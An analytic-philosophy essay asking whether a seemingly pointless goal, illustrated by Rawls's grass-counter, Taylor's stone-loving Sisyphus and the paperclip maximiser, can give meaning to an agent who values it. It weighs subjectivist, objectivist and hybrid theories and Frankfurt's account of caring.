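# Can an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, give meaning to an agent that values it?

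## The question and the terms it needs

Analytic philosophers who study meaning in life disagree about whether a goal that looks pointless can give meaning to the life of an agent that values it. Three imagined agents illustrate the dispute. The political philosopher John Rawls described a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass. In Richard Taylor's version of the myth of Sisyphus, the gods condemn him to roll a stone up a hill for ever, but take pity on him and make him love rolling it. Writers on AI safety imagined the paperclip maximiser, a highly capable machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist.

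All three spend their time on the thing they want. The man is content, Sisyphus is more than content, and the machine makes its paperclips, whether or not it feels anything. Many people still sense that something is missing, at least from the first two lives. Are they right, and if so, what is missing?

### Meaning as a kind of value

Philosophers use the word "meaning" more narrowly than people do in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports wide agreement that meaning in life is a final value, that it comes in degrees, and that it is conceptually distinct from happiness and moral rightness. A final value is worth having for its own sake. Because meaning comes in degrees, one life, or one part of a life, can have more of it than another.

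Antti Kauppinen (2014), in *Meaning and Happiness*, treats "meaningful" as a word that works like "tall": we call a life meaningful when it has more meaning than some portion of the lives we are comparing it with. Because that verdict changes with the comparison, he would rather ask which features make a life more or less meaningful. For the grass-counter, it is better to ask whether his counting adds any meaning to his life than whether his life as a whole deserves the label "meaningless".

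Philosophers usually distinguish meaning from happiness with the experience machine, a thought experiment Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. A person plugs into a device that gives her whatever experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel, while none of it happens outside her head. Her life could be very happy, but hardly anyone considers it meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does cite a dissenter.

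Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, illustrates the contrast between meaning and morality with an example. She stays up all night sewing the wings onto her daughter's Halloween costume. She doesn't believe that losing the sleep is good for her, that duty requires it, or that the world will be better for it. She does it out of love, and she thinks openness to reasons of this sort is at the core of our ability to live meaningful lives. All of this concerns only the concepts. Someone can still hold that a wicked or miserable life must be meaningless, but they need an argument beyond the meanings of the words.

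Meaning *in* life also differs from the meaning *of* life, which concerns whether the human species, or the universe, has a point. Matthew Hammerton observes in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* that a person can coherently think that the universe has no point and that individual lives still gain meaning from their connection to valuable things. So if the claim that nothing matters on a cosmic scale counts against meaning in the grass-counter's life, it also counts against meaning in Einstein's.

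Philosophers developed these definitions with human beings in mind. Most who have considered whether animals or infants can have meaning in their lives deny it, although a few have recently argued that they can. Applying the concept to a machine extends it further. For now, a machine's "life" can mean the whole course of its activity.

A minority suspect that meaning is just well-being, or some part of it, rather than a separate value. Well-being in this debate means how well a life goes for the person living it. It is broader than happiness, and on some theories it includes goods she need not feel, such as achievement. Hammerton, drawing on the philosopher Ben Bradley, explains why the suspicion is serious. Theories of well-being and theories of meaning both come in subjective, objective and mixed forms, and both appeal to much the same goods, such as desire fulfilment, knowledge, love and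 achievement. The two sets of theorists may therefore be describing the same thing.

The experience machine helps less here than it did with happiness. Suppose scientists kidnap you in your sleep and plug you in, and you never notice. Most of us would say they have made your life go worse *for you*. If that is right, the good the machine takes away may be part of your well-being, and we don't need a further good called meaning to explain the loss.

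Hammerton thinks the challenge can be answered. He proposes that meaning and well-being depend on the same goods, but that a balance among those goods improves well-being, whereas only their total matters for meaning. Late in life, Charles Darwin regretted that he had stopped reading poetry. Reading more of it and doing less biology might well have improved his well-being, but would probably have made his life less meaningful.

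Christopher Woodard, in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, is more doubtful. In ordinary thought, a life can't have less meaning than none, while suffering and wickedness can always get worse. This lower limit makes meaning look different from well-being, but also from any other final value, and he explores the possibility that meaning is good only for its effects.

This dispute makes little difference to the cases of the three agents. If meaning were part of well-being, we would ask whether counting grass makes the man's life go better for him in that respect, and philosophers would disagree in much the same way.

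### Arbitrary, trivial, whimsical and harmful goals

The examples in this literature combine different objections. In *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, Daan Evers (2017) quotes Thaddeus Metz's list of projects that critics think could not make a life meaningful merely because somebody wanted to pursue them. The list includes collecting bottle tops and lining up balls of torn newspaper in neat rows, but also harming others, which is surely objectionable for a quite different reason.

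A goal is arbitrary when the agent can give no reason for it beyond the fact of having it. The grass-counter has such a goal if he can tell us only that he wants to count. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. It need not be arbitrary, since the agent may have good reasons for it. Wolf labours over her philosophy articles past the point where it does her any good, and she can explain that she wants the argument to be sound and the writing to be clear.

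A goal is trivial if it matters little, for good or ill, whether anyone achieves it. The philosopher Charles Taylor's example is keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head. A trivial goal need not be arbitrary, because an agent can have a reason for pursuing something of little worth. Wolf imagines a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. If he does it because he reveres the book, his goal isn't arbitrary, but it is trivial, since another copy of a widely available novel is worth almost nothing. An arbitrary goal can also be worthwhile. A woman who spent years restoring a marsh, and could say only that she wanted it restored, would have a goal that is arbitrary by the definition above but not trivial.

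Whimsy has to do with how a goal begins. Suppose someone buys a cello on impulse and decides to learn to play it. The impulse has no bearing on whether playing the cello is worthwhile, and after a year or two he may have excellent reasons to continue. The grass-counter's goal is hardly a whim if he has pursued it for forty years.

A harmful goal is one whose pursuit damages other people or things of value. A man who spends a decade ruining the business partner who cheated him has a harmful goal. He can give a reason for it, he did not adopt it on impulse, and the outcome is far from trivial for the partner.

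We need to keep these features apart because a single example often has several of them. Woodard discusses Metz's example of blowing up the Sphinx for fun, which is both whimsical and harmful, so if we recoil from it, we can't tell from the case alone which feature put us off. The paperclip maximiser is a poor test for the same reason. One more paperclip hardly matters, but a machine that turned everything within reach into paperclips would do enormous harm, and both facts are likely to affect how we react to the arbitrariness of its goal. Even the grass-counter, the cleanest of the three examples, has a goal that is trivial as well as arbitrary.

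### Subjectivism, objectivism and the hybrid view

Subjectivism is the view that what gives a life meaning depends only on the agent's own attitudes. Subjectivists disagree about which attitude counts (wanting something, caring about it, judging it important), and they commonly add that the agent must also get or do the thing. They will say that the grass-counter and the stone-loving Sisyphus lead meaningful lives, and that the machine does too if its pursuit of paperclips involves the right attitude.

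Objectivists hold that meaning depends at least partly on a worth that the agent's attitudes do not create. Pure objectivists hold that these attitudes are no part of what makes a life meaningful, though they may help a person keep working. They would say that the goals give none of the three lives meaning, because a count of blades of grass, a stone at the top of a hill and a heap of paperclips have too little of this worth.

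The hybrid view is a form of objectivism in this broad sense. It requires both elements of Wolf's slogan, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". She would say that the grass-counter and Sisyphus are attracted to activities that aren't objectively attractive, and that the machine, too, has at most the attraction.

The pure objectivist and the hybrid theorist therefore agree about these three agents, but they disagree about someone who does worthwhile work and doesn't care for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Mother Teresa who is bored by her charity work. Wolf doubts that worthwhile work done without any sense of engagement contributes to the meaning of a person's life. Kauppinen doesn't share this doubt, because he thinks it is irrelevant whether a person actually finds her life meaningful.

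Objectivism, as defined here, is a theory of what makes lives meaningful, which Evers points out is separate from a metaphysical theory of what value is. Expressivism, for example, is roughly the view that a person who calls something good is expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. An expressivist can still say that Sisyphus's life is meaningless however much he loves it, because she is applying her own standards, which require more than his love. J. J. C. Smart combined positions in this way in ethics, where he was both a utilitarian and an expressivist. If this is right, cases like the hair-keeper's may count against subjectivism about meaning, but they don't show that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes.

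### Two senses of "meaningful to her"

Wolf imagines a woman whose world revolves around her pet goldfish. If a friend says that looking after the fish is meaningful to her, he may mean that she feels it is meaningful, or that it in fact gives her life meaning.

Kauppinen says that psychologists usually define meaning in life as a person's own sense or assessment of it. He thinks this cannot be right, because people can be mistaken about how meaningful their lives are. Someone who spent their life filling in timesheets that were shredded unread might enjoy the work and believe in it, but their life would still have very little meaning. He adds that people who want more meaningful lives want to do something different, and would not be satisfied with a new attitude to what they already do. People can also fail to see meaning that their lives do have. Wolf gives the example of Tolstoy, who went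 through a period when he could see no value in the novels he had written.

An objectivist can therefore say that counting grass is meaningful to the man who does it, and mean only that it feels meaningful to him. A subjectivist may think the objectivist has conceded the dispute. Taylor wrote that an objectively pointless activity can acquire "a meaning for him whose existence it is", and how we interpret this depends largely on whether "for him" describes only how the activity feels to him.

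Many subjectivists, though, distinguish feeling that one's life has meaning from its actually having meaning. They think a life has meaning when the agent cares about something and attains it. They can therefore say that a woman in the experience machine who set out to write a novel, and is now sure she has written one, is wrong about her own life because she hasn't written it.

"Purpose" is ambiguous in the same way. A reader commenting on *The Paperclip Maximiser's Perspective*, a narrative on the forum LessWrong, credited the machine with "a single, simple and explicit purpose in life". This is true by stipulation if "purpose" means a goal, but if it means that the machine's existence has a point, the reader is assuming what is in dispute.

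Cheshire Calhoun (2022), herself a subjectivist, observes in *Theorizing About Meaning in Life* that theorists in this field often accuse one another of changing the subject. Critics say that subjectivists are really offering a theory of happy or authentic lives, and that objectivists are offering a theory of excellent or significant ones. She thinks this is partly because nobody has settled whether meaningfulness to others or to ourselves matters most. She also distrusts the obvious remedy of starting from clear cases. Choosing Einstein and Mother Teresa as examples of meaningful lives, and the grass-counter as an example of a meaningless one, already suggests that meaning is a matter of significance, or of contributing to something beyond oneself. If she is right, the grass-counter example can show what a subjectivist has to accept, but it can't refute subjectivism on its own. Taylor accepted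 that implication outright in the case of Sisyphus.

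## The case that valuing the goal is enough

### Taylor's Sisyphus

Taylor argued for the opposite view of Sisyphus before he settled on this one. *Good and Evil* (1970) starts from meaninglessness, which Taylor finds easier to picture than meaning, and takes as its perfect image the original myth, in which Sisyphus pushes a stone up a hill, it rolls back, and he pushes it up again forever. Taylor thinks this life is meaningless because nothing ever comes of the work, and the endlessness matters only for that reason. We need not imagine that Sisyphus suffers, and shrinking the stone to a pebble would not improve his life. Two people who carry a gem back and forth in a relay that neither can win are no better off than he is.

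Taylor considers two variations on the story. In one, the stones stay at the top of the hill and Sisyphus builds them into a beautiful, lasting temple. His labour now has a point, even if we doubt that it was worth the trouble. In the other, the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that makes him compulsively want to roll them. He has what he wants and will have it for ever. Taylor first concludes that the temple brings some meaning into Sisyphus's life and the substance brings none, since the work is as futile as before and Sisyphus embraces it only because of the substance.

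Taylor next compares this picture with real lives. The glow-worms in certain New Zealand caves are larvae that lie in the dark for months, catching insects on sticky threads. Each turns into a winged adult that can't eat, lives for a day or two, lays its eggs and is eaten by other larvae. Some cicadas spend seventeen years underground before a brief flight. Unlike these animals, people are aware of their goals and have a history, but Taylor thinks their lives follow much the same pattern. Most human effort goes into homes and families, so we differ from Sisyphus mainly in that our children repeat the work instead of us. What we build doesn't last either. Taylor describes a ruined farmhouse with a broken crib and a piece of a sled among the weeds, and says the temple ends up the same way.

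So if a life needs a lasting result in order to have meaning, hardly any life has it. Taylor then rejects the temple too. Suppose Sisyphus hated rolling the stones but badly wanted the temple, and after ages of toil he finishes it. He can now rest and look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls a picture of "infinite boredom". Nobody could crave a meaning like that. The Sisyphus with the substance in his veins always has something he wants to do and can do, and Taylor now thinks this may be the meaning we were looking for. The family in the farmhouse had it too, because they wanted to do the work and never imagined the house would stand for ever. A migrating bird has it, and we would do it no favour by caging it with plenty of food to save it the journey. Taylor concludes, "The meaning of life is from within us."

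If the argument works, it applies to any goal, however arbitrary. Taylor admits that no one could have reasoned their way to a desire to roll stones. He doesn't think this counts against the desire, because the same is true of a bird's urge to migrate and our own will to live.

But comparing our lives to that of the original Sisyphus assumes that whatever ends has come to nothing. A doctor who cures a child of meningitis has still succeeded even if the patient dies at eighty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply to Tolstoy, who thought that nothing is worth doing unless it makes a permanent difference. According to this reply, preventing people's suffering is surely worthwhile even if they and their helpers will all die.

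Taylor also rejects the temple too quickly. The finished temple is a nightmare because Sisyphus has nothing left to do, and he would be just as bored if he had finished something worthless. Taylor compares a man who loves futile work with a man who hates worthwhile work and then sits idle for ever. He leaves out a Sisyphus who loves building and starts a new temple whenever he finishes one. Most people would surely choose that life over the life of a Sisyphus who loves rolling stones. A defender of Taylor could say that they would choose it only because it is more varied. That may be true, but Taylor needs to show that the temples themselves add nothing, and the boredom of a Sisyphus with nothing left to build doesn't show that. Wolf, who calls the stone-rolling Sisyphus who loves his work Sisyphus Fulfilled, thinks his life still lacks something.

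Taylor later abandoned this position. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, he held that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. Rolling the same stone up the same hill does not seem creative.

### Rawls's grass-counter

The grass-counter comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), in an argument about a person's good rather than meaning. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that is rational for that person. A plan is rational if it follows certain principles of choice, such as using effective means and preferring a plan that achieves everything another would and more, and if the person would choose it after careful thought and with full knowledge of the relevant facts.

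Rawls adds a generalisation about human psychology, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy exercising their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the abilities develop or the activity becomes more complex. This helps explain why rational plans tend to include the things we ordinarily consider good. Rawls wants his definition to hold even if the principle is false, so he imagines someone who is an exception to it.

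Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, so a lack of ability doesn't explain his choice. Rawls admits that we would look for another explanation. Perhaps the man developed an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if it is his nature to enjoy only this, and he can't feasibly be changed, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting. Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for this man.

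Rawls does not say that the counting gives the man's life meaning. To reach that conclusion, we would have to add that whatever determines a person's good also determines the meaning of his life. Those who think meaning is just a part of well-being may accept this. Others can agree with Rawls that the counting is good for the man but deny that it makes his life any more meaningful, just as a hot bath can be good for him without adding meaning to his life.

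We would also have to decide whether pleasure is the attitude that gives meaning. Rawls says that the man enjoys counting, but not whether he cares about the totals or would be upset to learn that he had missed a corner of the lawn. Subjectivists about meaning usually require more than enjoyment, and Harry Frankfurt, the most influential of them, requires caring or love.

The condition that nobody can feasibly change the man also matters, because it makes counting grass the best plan open to him. But the best plan open to someone may contain little meaning. For a prisoner in solitary confinement, the best plan might be to exercise and sleep as much as possible.

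### Four arguments for subjectivism

Taylor bases his subjectivism on a bleak view of what people achieve, which a subjectivist doesn't have to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four other arguments, of which the broadest is about value in general. It starts from the premise that some people's lives have meaning. If that meaning depended on a worth that attitudes don't create, such a worth would have to exist. But nobody has given a credible account of it in either natural or supernatural terms, so the meaning must come from people's attitudes.

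This is what typically draws philosophers to subjectivism, according to the Encyclopedia. The view dominated in the mid-twentieth century, when positivism and existentialism were influential. It lost ground in the last quarter, as more philosophers came to think they could defend claims about objective value by showing how well those claims fit our considered judgements.

Objectivists deny that every account of objective value has failed. Even if every account has, someone who is surer that meaning requires objective worth than that anybody's life has meaning should conclude that no life has any. And even if meaning does come from attitudes, these need not be the agent's own. Some philosophers have proposed that meaning depends on the attitudes of a group, in which case the grass-counter's neighbours could deprive his counting of meaning by not valuing it. Evers's expressivist can also do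 without mind-independent value and still say that loving the goal isn't enough.

Other subjectivists argue from authenticity. They say that a person's life is meaningful when she is true to herself. What she cares about reveals who she really is, so her life has meaning to the extent that it serves what she cares about. The argument has some force even for the grass-counter. If he gave up counting grass to please his family and spent forty years as an actuary, we could understand his complaint that he had never lived his own life.

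Charles Taylor and other critics reply that a person can't realise herself through just anything. Keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, for example, is not a way of being true to oneself. A subjectivist will ask why not, if the hairs are what the person cares about most. A simpler objection is that authenticity may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient.

The argument from absorption starts from the observation that people often find meaning when they are absorbed in work or a relationship, and seldom when they are bored or frustrated. Since absorption is a state of mind, the subjectivist infers that meaning depends on the person's state of mind.

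But people can become absorbed in almost anything, including slot machines and Wolf's examples of long-distance spitting and collecting a big ball of string. Some meaningful work, such as nursing a parent with dementia, is often tedious. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the view of many subjectivists that we must actually attain what we care about, since a person in the experience machine could be wholly absorbed without attaining anything they care about.

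The remaining argument draws on Bernard Williams's account of a person's reasons for going on with her life, which Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*. Suppose someone is calmly considering whether to go on living. A desire for lunch gives her no reason to, because she will only need lunch if she stays alive. Williams called a desire "categorical" if it could give her such a reason, and he called the undertakings that flow from categorical desires "ground projects". He thought that these projects give a life meaning to a significant degree. They differ from one person to another. If meaning is whatever gives this particular person a reason to continue, the subjectivist argues, we should look for it in her own desires.

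The usual objection is that having a motive is different from having a good reason. The goal of having 3,732 hairs may get a man out of bed every morning without giving him a good reason to get up. David Wiggins says that the will "craves objective reasons" and often "could not go forward unless it thought it had them". So someone who came to believe that her project mattered only because she had chosen it might lose her motivation to pursue it.

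Even if Wiggins is right about this, he has shown only that people often need to *believe* their projects are worth something, and a false belief could meet that need. He also says "often", so the grass-counter may be an exception. The grass-counter turns up at the park every day even though he can give no reason for counting.

An objectivist can accept much of the last three arguments. Wolf already believes that a meaningful life requires engagement, so she can agree that the engagement should be authentic and absorbing and give the person a reason to go on. But she denies that such engagement is enough. Of the four arguments, only the one about value gives a reason to rule out a further condition.

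Parmer (2021), in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, argues that we can explain how people become fulfilled without mentioning objective value. He distinguishes being fulfilled from feeling fulfilled, much as we distinguish being in danger from feeling afraid. A person is fulfilled by something if she cares about it and does the things that caring disposes her to do. Caring usually becomes deeper and richer with practice. Parmer, for example, once had what he calls a sophomoric view of philosophy. By doing philosophy, he learned that doing it well requires careful engagement with other people's arguments, and he began to worry about important texts he hadn't read. He could learn this without discovering that philosophy is objectively valuable. Parmer therefore thinks it is up to objectivists to show that the explanation needs objective value.

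This seems right as an account of how caring grows. Someone could presumably come to care more about counting grass in the same way, by learning about the process, such as how wind causes counting errors. But an objectivist can grant all of this and still ask why richer caring about such a thing should make a life more meaningful. Parmer claims only that a thing without objective value can make a person's life meaningful *for her*. He insists that he means more by this than how she feels about it, but the objectivist will want him to say more about what else he means.

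### Subjectivists who accept the odd cases

Most subjectivists would rather not say that a life of hair-keeping is meaningful, so many of them restrict which attitudes can give a life meaning. Calhoun requires the agent to judge that she has good reason to value the thing highly for its own sake. A man who says he just wants to count grass doesn't seem to make that judgement, so his counting would give his life no meaning. It could give his life meaning if he wrongly believed that he had an excellent reason to count.

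Martela (2022), in *Axiological Values Grounded in Basic Motivational Dispositions*, tries to rescue subjectivism from its counterintuitive implications by appealing to human nature. He connects the values people consciously choose with "proto-values", especially evolved dispositions to seek certain psychological and social experiences. Counting blades of grass alone doesn't look like a promising way to satisfy these dispositions. But subjectivists who accept this account give up part of their original idea, because an agent's caring about something is no longer enough if it has too little to do with the needs of the species.

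Others accept the odd cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frans Svensson and Raymond Belliotti are willing to say that keeping 3,732 hairs on one's head can give meaning to a life. In *A Subjectivist Account of Life's Meaning* (2017), Svensson accuses objectivist theories of elitism. He interprets Williams's categorical desires as those that partly make up a person's practical identity, which is roughly her conception of herself as someone whose life is worth living. On his account, a life has meaning to the extent that such desires are in fact fulfilled. Satisfying a passing fancy or an urge that feels alien to the person does not count.

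Belliotti's conditions are also demanding. He requires an active engagement that "vivifies" a person who has freely created or accepted the projects she cares about most. So neither philosopher has to find meaning in every silly hobby. The hair-keeper would qualify only if the hairs were central to who he is.

These restrictions make the odd cases rarer, but the remaining ones are no easier to accept. On Svensson's theory, life is meaningful for a man who counts his hairs and says he would have no reason to live without them. Most of us would pity him, whereas we would shrug at a man who counted his hairs because the idea amused him.

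The charge of elitism has some appeal because it is uncomfortable to tell a contented person that his life has little meaning. But an objectivist can think that one life has less meaning than another without thinking that the person living it matters less. Objective standards also needn't be high, and looking after a friend or bringing up a child would meet most of them.

Defenders of odd cases can also appeal to Calhoun's second reason for distrusting arguments from clear cases. Moral philosophers can test their theories against many shared judgements about which acts are right and wrong, but Calhoun thinks that we have nothing comparable for meaning. People don't have firm and common views on whether it is meaningful to do jigsaw puzzles, read the classics of English literature or admire cloud-covered mountains, and they tend to feel that they need a theory to tell them. But the hair-keeper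 is a more extreme case than any of these, and we can be quite confident about him even if we are unsure about jigsaw puzzles.

Morioka (2015), in *Is Meaning in Life Comparable?*, defends trivial lives on different grounds. Metz had written that Nelson Mandela's and Mother Teresa's lives would not have been notably important if they had worked to keep everyone's toenails trimmed. Morioka replies that a life spent only trimming toenails can have the "utmost meaning". In his view, the central question about meaning is the one a person asks in a crisis: does my life, as it is, have any meaning at all? He holds that only she can answer it, and only about her own actual life. The answer is yes or no, and nobody can compare it with anyone else's.

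Morioka denies that this makes him a subjectivist in Metz's sense, because subjectivists make claims about the meaning of other people's lives. On Morioka's view, we can't criticize the grass-counter, but we also can't say that the counting gives his life meaning. Metz objects to such first-person approaches because we care whether our spouses' and children's lives are meaningful, and not just for the sake of our own. Morioka agrees that we care about this, but says that it is a different kind of meaning. Most of the dispute about grass-counting seems to be about that kind.

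### Thick subjectivism

Recent subjectivists disagree about whether anything outside the agent's experience matters. Hauskeller (2025), in *Meaning in Life*, holds that we can find meaning only in how we experience living our lives. Svensson thinks the agent's desires must actually be fulfilled. Suppose the grass-counter's eyesight fails and his totals are badly wrong, though he never finds out. If he wanted to know how many blades there are, Svensson would have to say that his life has less meaning than he thought. On Hauskeller's view, he seems to have lost nothing, since he experiences his days just as before.

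Scripter is more concerned with the agent's past. He is writing about people who lose their jobs to automation and are often told that they can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in hobbies or civic life. Scripter thinks this reassurance overlooks how people come to have sources of meaning. He calls a theory "thick" if it ties meaning to relations that a person has built up over her life, and "thin" if it considers her attitudes without their history. A designer who has spent thirty years becoming good at her work can't simply transfer her commitment to the local choir, which may be an excellent source of meaning for others but isn't one for her, at least not yet.

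Several existing theories, including Svensson's, are thick in this sense. Kirsten Egerstrom holds that a part of a person's life is meaningful if it is fundamental to who she is and she endorses it. In Michael Cholbi's theory, meaning depends on whether she welcomes the future that her practical identity offers her enough to justify devoting her life to it. Scripter argues that, on all such theories, we can't create meaning simply by adopting a new attitude.

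A thick theory can still admit grass-counting. The man could have started at twelve and now be sixty, with a shelf of notebooks, a weekly route through the parks, and a method he invented for lawns with curved edges. He could think of himself as someone who counts grass and be glad to be that person. He would then meet Egerstrom's conditions, and nothing in Scripter's definition of thickness would exclude him. Scripter says that we may add an objective condition, so that only projects of sufficient value give meaning, but he treats this as optional. Requiring a history therefore rules out a man who recently took up counting on a whim, but it does not rule out a goal for being trivial or for being one that the agent can't justify.

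The longer story probably makes the man seem less absurd. This may be because history matters to meaning, as Scripter thinks, or because the story includes things that objectivists value anyway, such as skill, ingenuity and persistence. To tell which, we would have to remove these and leave only the forty-eight years, and the man then starts to look much as he did in Rawls's example.

Suppose the council paves over the parks. The man would grieve. Scripter, who extends Cholbi's account of grief from the death of people to the loss of careers, could say that his grief shows how much of his identity he has lost. An objectivist can accept that the loss is real and deserves sympathy. She would say that he has lost what he loved and what organised his days, and that this can happen to someone whose days had little meaning.

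Taylor's Sisyphus is a harder case for the thick subjectivist. The gods gave him his love of stones all at once, so on the first morning he has no history with them, although Scripter allows that sudden transformations can happen. After a thousand years he has a long history with them, but every day of it has been the same, and it is not obvious that someone can build an identity from repetition alone.

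## What it takes to value a goal authentically

Whether Sisyphus can build an identity around rolling stones depends partly on what kind of attitude the gods gave him. "Wanting" covers everything from a passing urge to a lifelong calling, and few subjectivists think that just any want is enough. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love*, a review of Harry Frankfurt's book of that name, quotes his complaint that the notion of desire is "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp". We can roughly rank the attitudes that subjectivists discuss from weak to strong, and ask what would have to be true for the grass-counter to have each one.

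### From a disposition to caring

An agent is disposed to bring something about if it tends to act in ways that produce it and adjusts when something gets in the way. An insect that dodges a hand has this kind of disposition. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, calls such behaviour intelligent because the insect keeps adapting to the hand's movements, although it doesn't deliberate. To be disposed to count grass, the grass-counter would only need to end up counting whenever he came near a lawn, which he could do while sleepwalking.

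To want something, an agent must also have the outcome in mind and find it attractive. The grass-counter now looks forward to a total, waits for a dry day and brings a notebook. Wanting the total is still only a small part of valuing it. Some philosophers think that a desire always gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it, but Frankfurt says that it gives him only "a problem", which is whether to accept the desire or disown it. He imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. In Frankfurt's view, this desire is closer to a muscle spasm than to something the father really wants. Firing a pistol would satisfy it, but he has no reason to fire, not even a weak one that his other reasons outweigh.

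A second imaginary man also counts grass, but he hates it. He arrives late for work because he can't leave a verge unfinished, and he has seen two doctors about it. An observer in the park couldn't tell him from Rawls's man. He is disposed to count, and in the thin sense he wants to, so if any want were enough for meaning, his counting would be meaningful too.

The second man is excluded if we require that the agent *want* to want the thing. In Frankfurt's account, people can step back from their desires and take sides among them, and a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her. The grass-counter is happy to be moved by his desire to count, while the second man spends his afternoons acting on the same desire without wanting it to move him.

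Even so, a person can meet this condition without much conviction, since Frankfurt allows that we may accept a desire "in weary resignation". Suppose the compulsive counter gives up on doctors at fifty and decides that this is what he is like. He seems to have accepted the desire, but it would be strange to say that his counting has started to give his life meaning.

Caring about something takes more than being willing to act on a desire. Someone may feel like flicking a crumb off the table, and willingly do it, without caring about the crumb. She wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. Frankfurt says that when we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, and we try to revive the desire if it fades. So the grass-counter cares about counting only if he would regard losing interest in it as a lapse. If his interest faded, he might try a new park to revive it. The resigned compulsive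 doesn't care about counting in this sense, because he would be delighted to lose interest in it.

A person cares wholeheartedly when no part of her opposes what she cares about. Frankfurt thinks love is a kind of caring that we can't turn on or off at will. The lover cares about a particular thing for its own sake, and nothing else would be an equivalent substitute. If the grass-counter would be just as happy counting pebbles, he may love counting, but he doesn't love counting grass. Strong feelings and a high opinion of the thing loved often accompany love, but neither is essential to it.

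Neither the man who loves counting nor the man who counts compulsively can just decide to stop. Frankfurt thinks they differ because the lover identifies with the force that moves him, which makes that force his own. For simplicity, Frankfurt assumes that lovers are never in conflict, but he admits that often the most we can say is that part of someone loves a thing and part of her doesn't. A grass-counter might be proud of his notebooks on Monday and ashamed of them on Tuesday. A subjectivist who thinks meaning comes in degrees could say that counting gives him less meaning than it would give a man with no doubts.

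*Desire and Meaning in Life* offers a simpler theory, on which caring about something means wanting it, or its wellbeing, for its own sake. A thing makes a person's life more meaningful for her if she has it and wants it strongly enough to keep wanting it even when that makes her significantly less happy overall. The grass-counter would meet this condition if he still wanted to count despite backache and ridicule. But the compulsive counter's desire also persists through misery. If he counts only to quiet his anxiety, the theory can exclude him because he doesn't want to count for its own sake. If he does want to count for its own sake, and hates that he does, it is hard to see how the theory could exclude him without appealing again to what he wants to want.

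### Reasons to live and reasons to value

A person can care wholeheartedly about a football club without thinking that it makes life worth continuing. The categorical desires that Williams and Svensson rely on require more than this kind of caring. Even if the grass-counter spends his days counting, he has such a desire only if, when he asked himself why he should stay alive, his answer would include the lawns he hasn't counted yet.

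Frankfurt thinks Williams has this backwards. Only seriously depressed people need a project to make them want to go on living. The rest of us love living, presumably because of natural selection, and we take up projects because we will be alive anyway and don't want to be bored. We can agree that a woman had a reason to fight off an attacker without knowing what projects she had.

This seems right about why people stay alive, but it is a weaker objection to using categorical desires as a test of meaning. A project could give someone a reason to continue living, one she would find if she looked for it, even if it isn't what keeps her going from day to day. Williams's critics would have to show that a person whose only reason to live was that she loved living, and who had nothing in particular to live for, would have as much meaning in her life as anyone else.

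Calhoun's condition, that the agent judge she has good reason to value the thing for its own sake, seems to be the most demanding. It follows from her view of how we should use the word "meaningful". Calhoun (2024), in *Geografías de la vida con sentido*, a Spanish translation of a 2015 article, points out that we already have "significant", "admirable" and "excellent" for praising lives. If "meaningful" were only another word of praise, we could drop it. She also imagines a standard on which teaching philosophy and teaching biology are equally good. If that standard settled how meaningful each was, it would be a mistake for someone to go on asking which would be more meaningful *for her*. Calhoun thinks the question makes sense, and proposes that we use "meaningful" for lives whose use of time is intelligible to the person living them.

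*Review of Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun* (Kauppinen, 2019) describes how Calhoun classifies the ways a person spends time. The grass-counter's afternoons in the park would be "primary" spending, because he thinks they are worthwhile for their own sake. Solving mathematical problems for a fee is "entailed" spending, because it pays for the afternoons. Counting ceiling tiles at the dentist's is filler, and filing his taxes is something a norm requires. On Calhoun's account, meaning comes from the primary spending. Devotion to a great cause can therefore make a life less meaningful than a modest project would, if the cause consists mostly of committee meetings that the person would rather skip.

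Calhoun applies this to a woman who collects lint. If a compulsion drives her, her life may well be meaningless. If she endorses what she does, our impression that it is meaningless shows only that we can't see things from her perspective. Kauppinen replies that even the wholehearted lint collector may deserve our compassion. He also objects that Calhoun's account makes watching *The Wire* meaningful in the same sense as brokering peace in the Middle East, if the person values both for their own sake.

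Calhoun's condition is stricter than Frankfurt's about arbitrary goals. It tends to exclude them, as in the case of a man who just wants to count, but it allows trivial goals that the agent thinks well of. Frankfurt's account allows both, because he thinks that love doesn't rest on reasons. He notes that parents have loved children in whom they could see no particular merit.

Parents are also a difficulty for Calhoun, since a mother who "just loves" her son might struggle to say what reason she has. Calhoun could answer that the mother judges she has a reason even if she can't put it into words. But the same might be true of the grass-counter, in which case arbitrary goals would qualify again. People can also judge that they have a reason to value something without caring about it, as plenty of people who think they have excellent reason to value opera do. These attitudes therefore form only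 a rough ladder, because someone can have a later one without having all the earlier ones.

### Cracks in the pavement

Frankfurt believes that if a person cares about something, it is important to her. Something she doesn't care about can also be important to her, but only because it affects something she does care about. Vitamins, for example, were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health.

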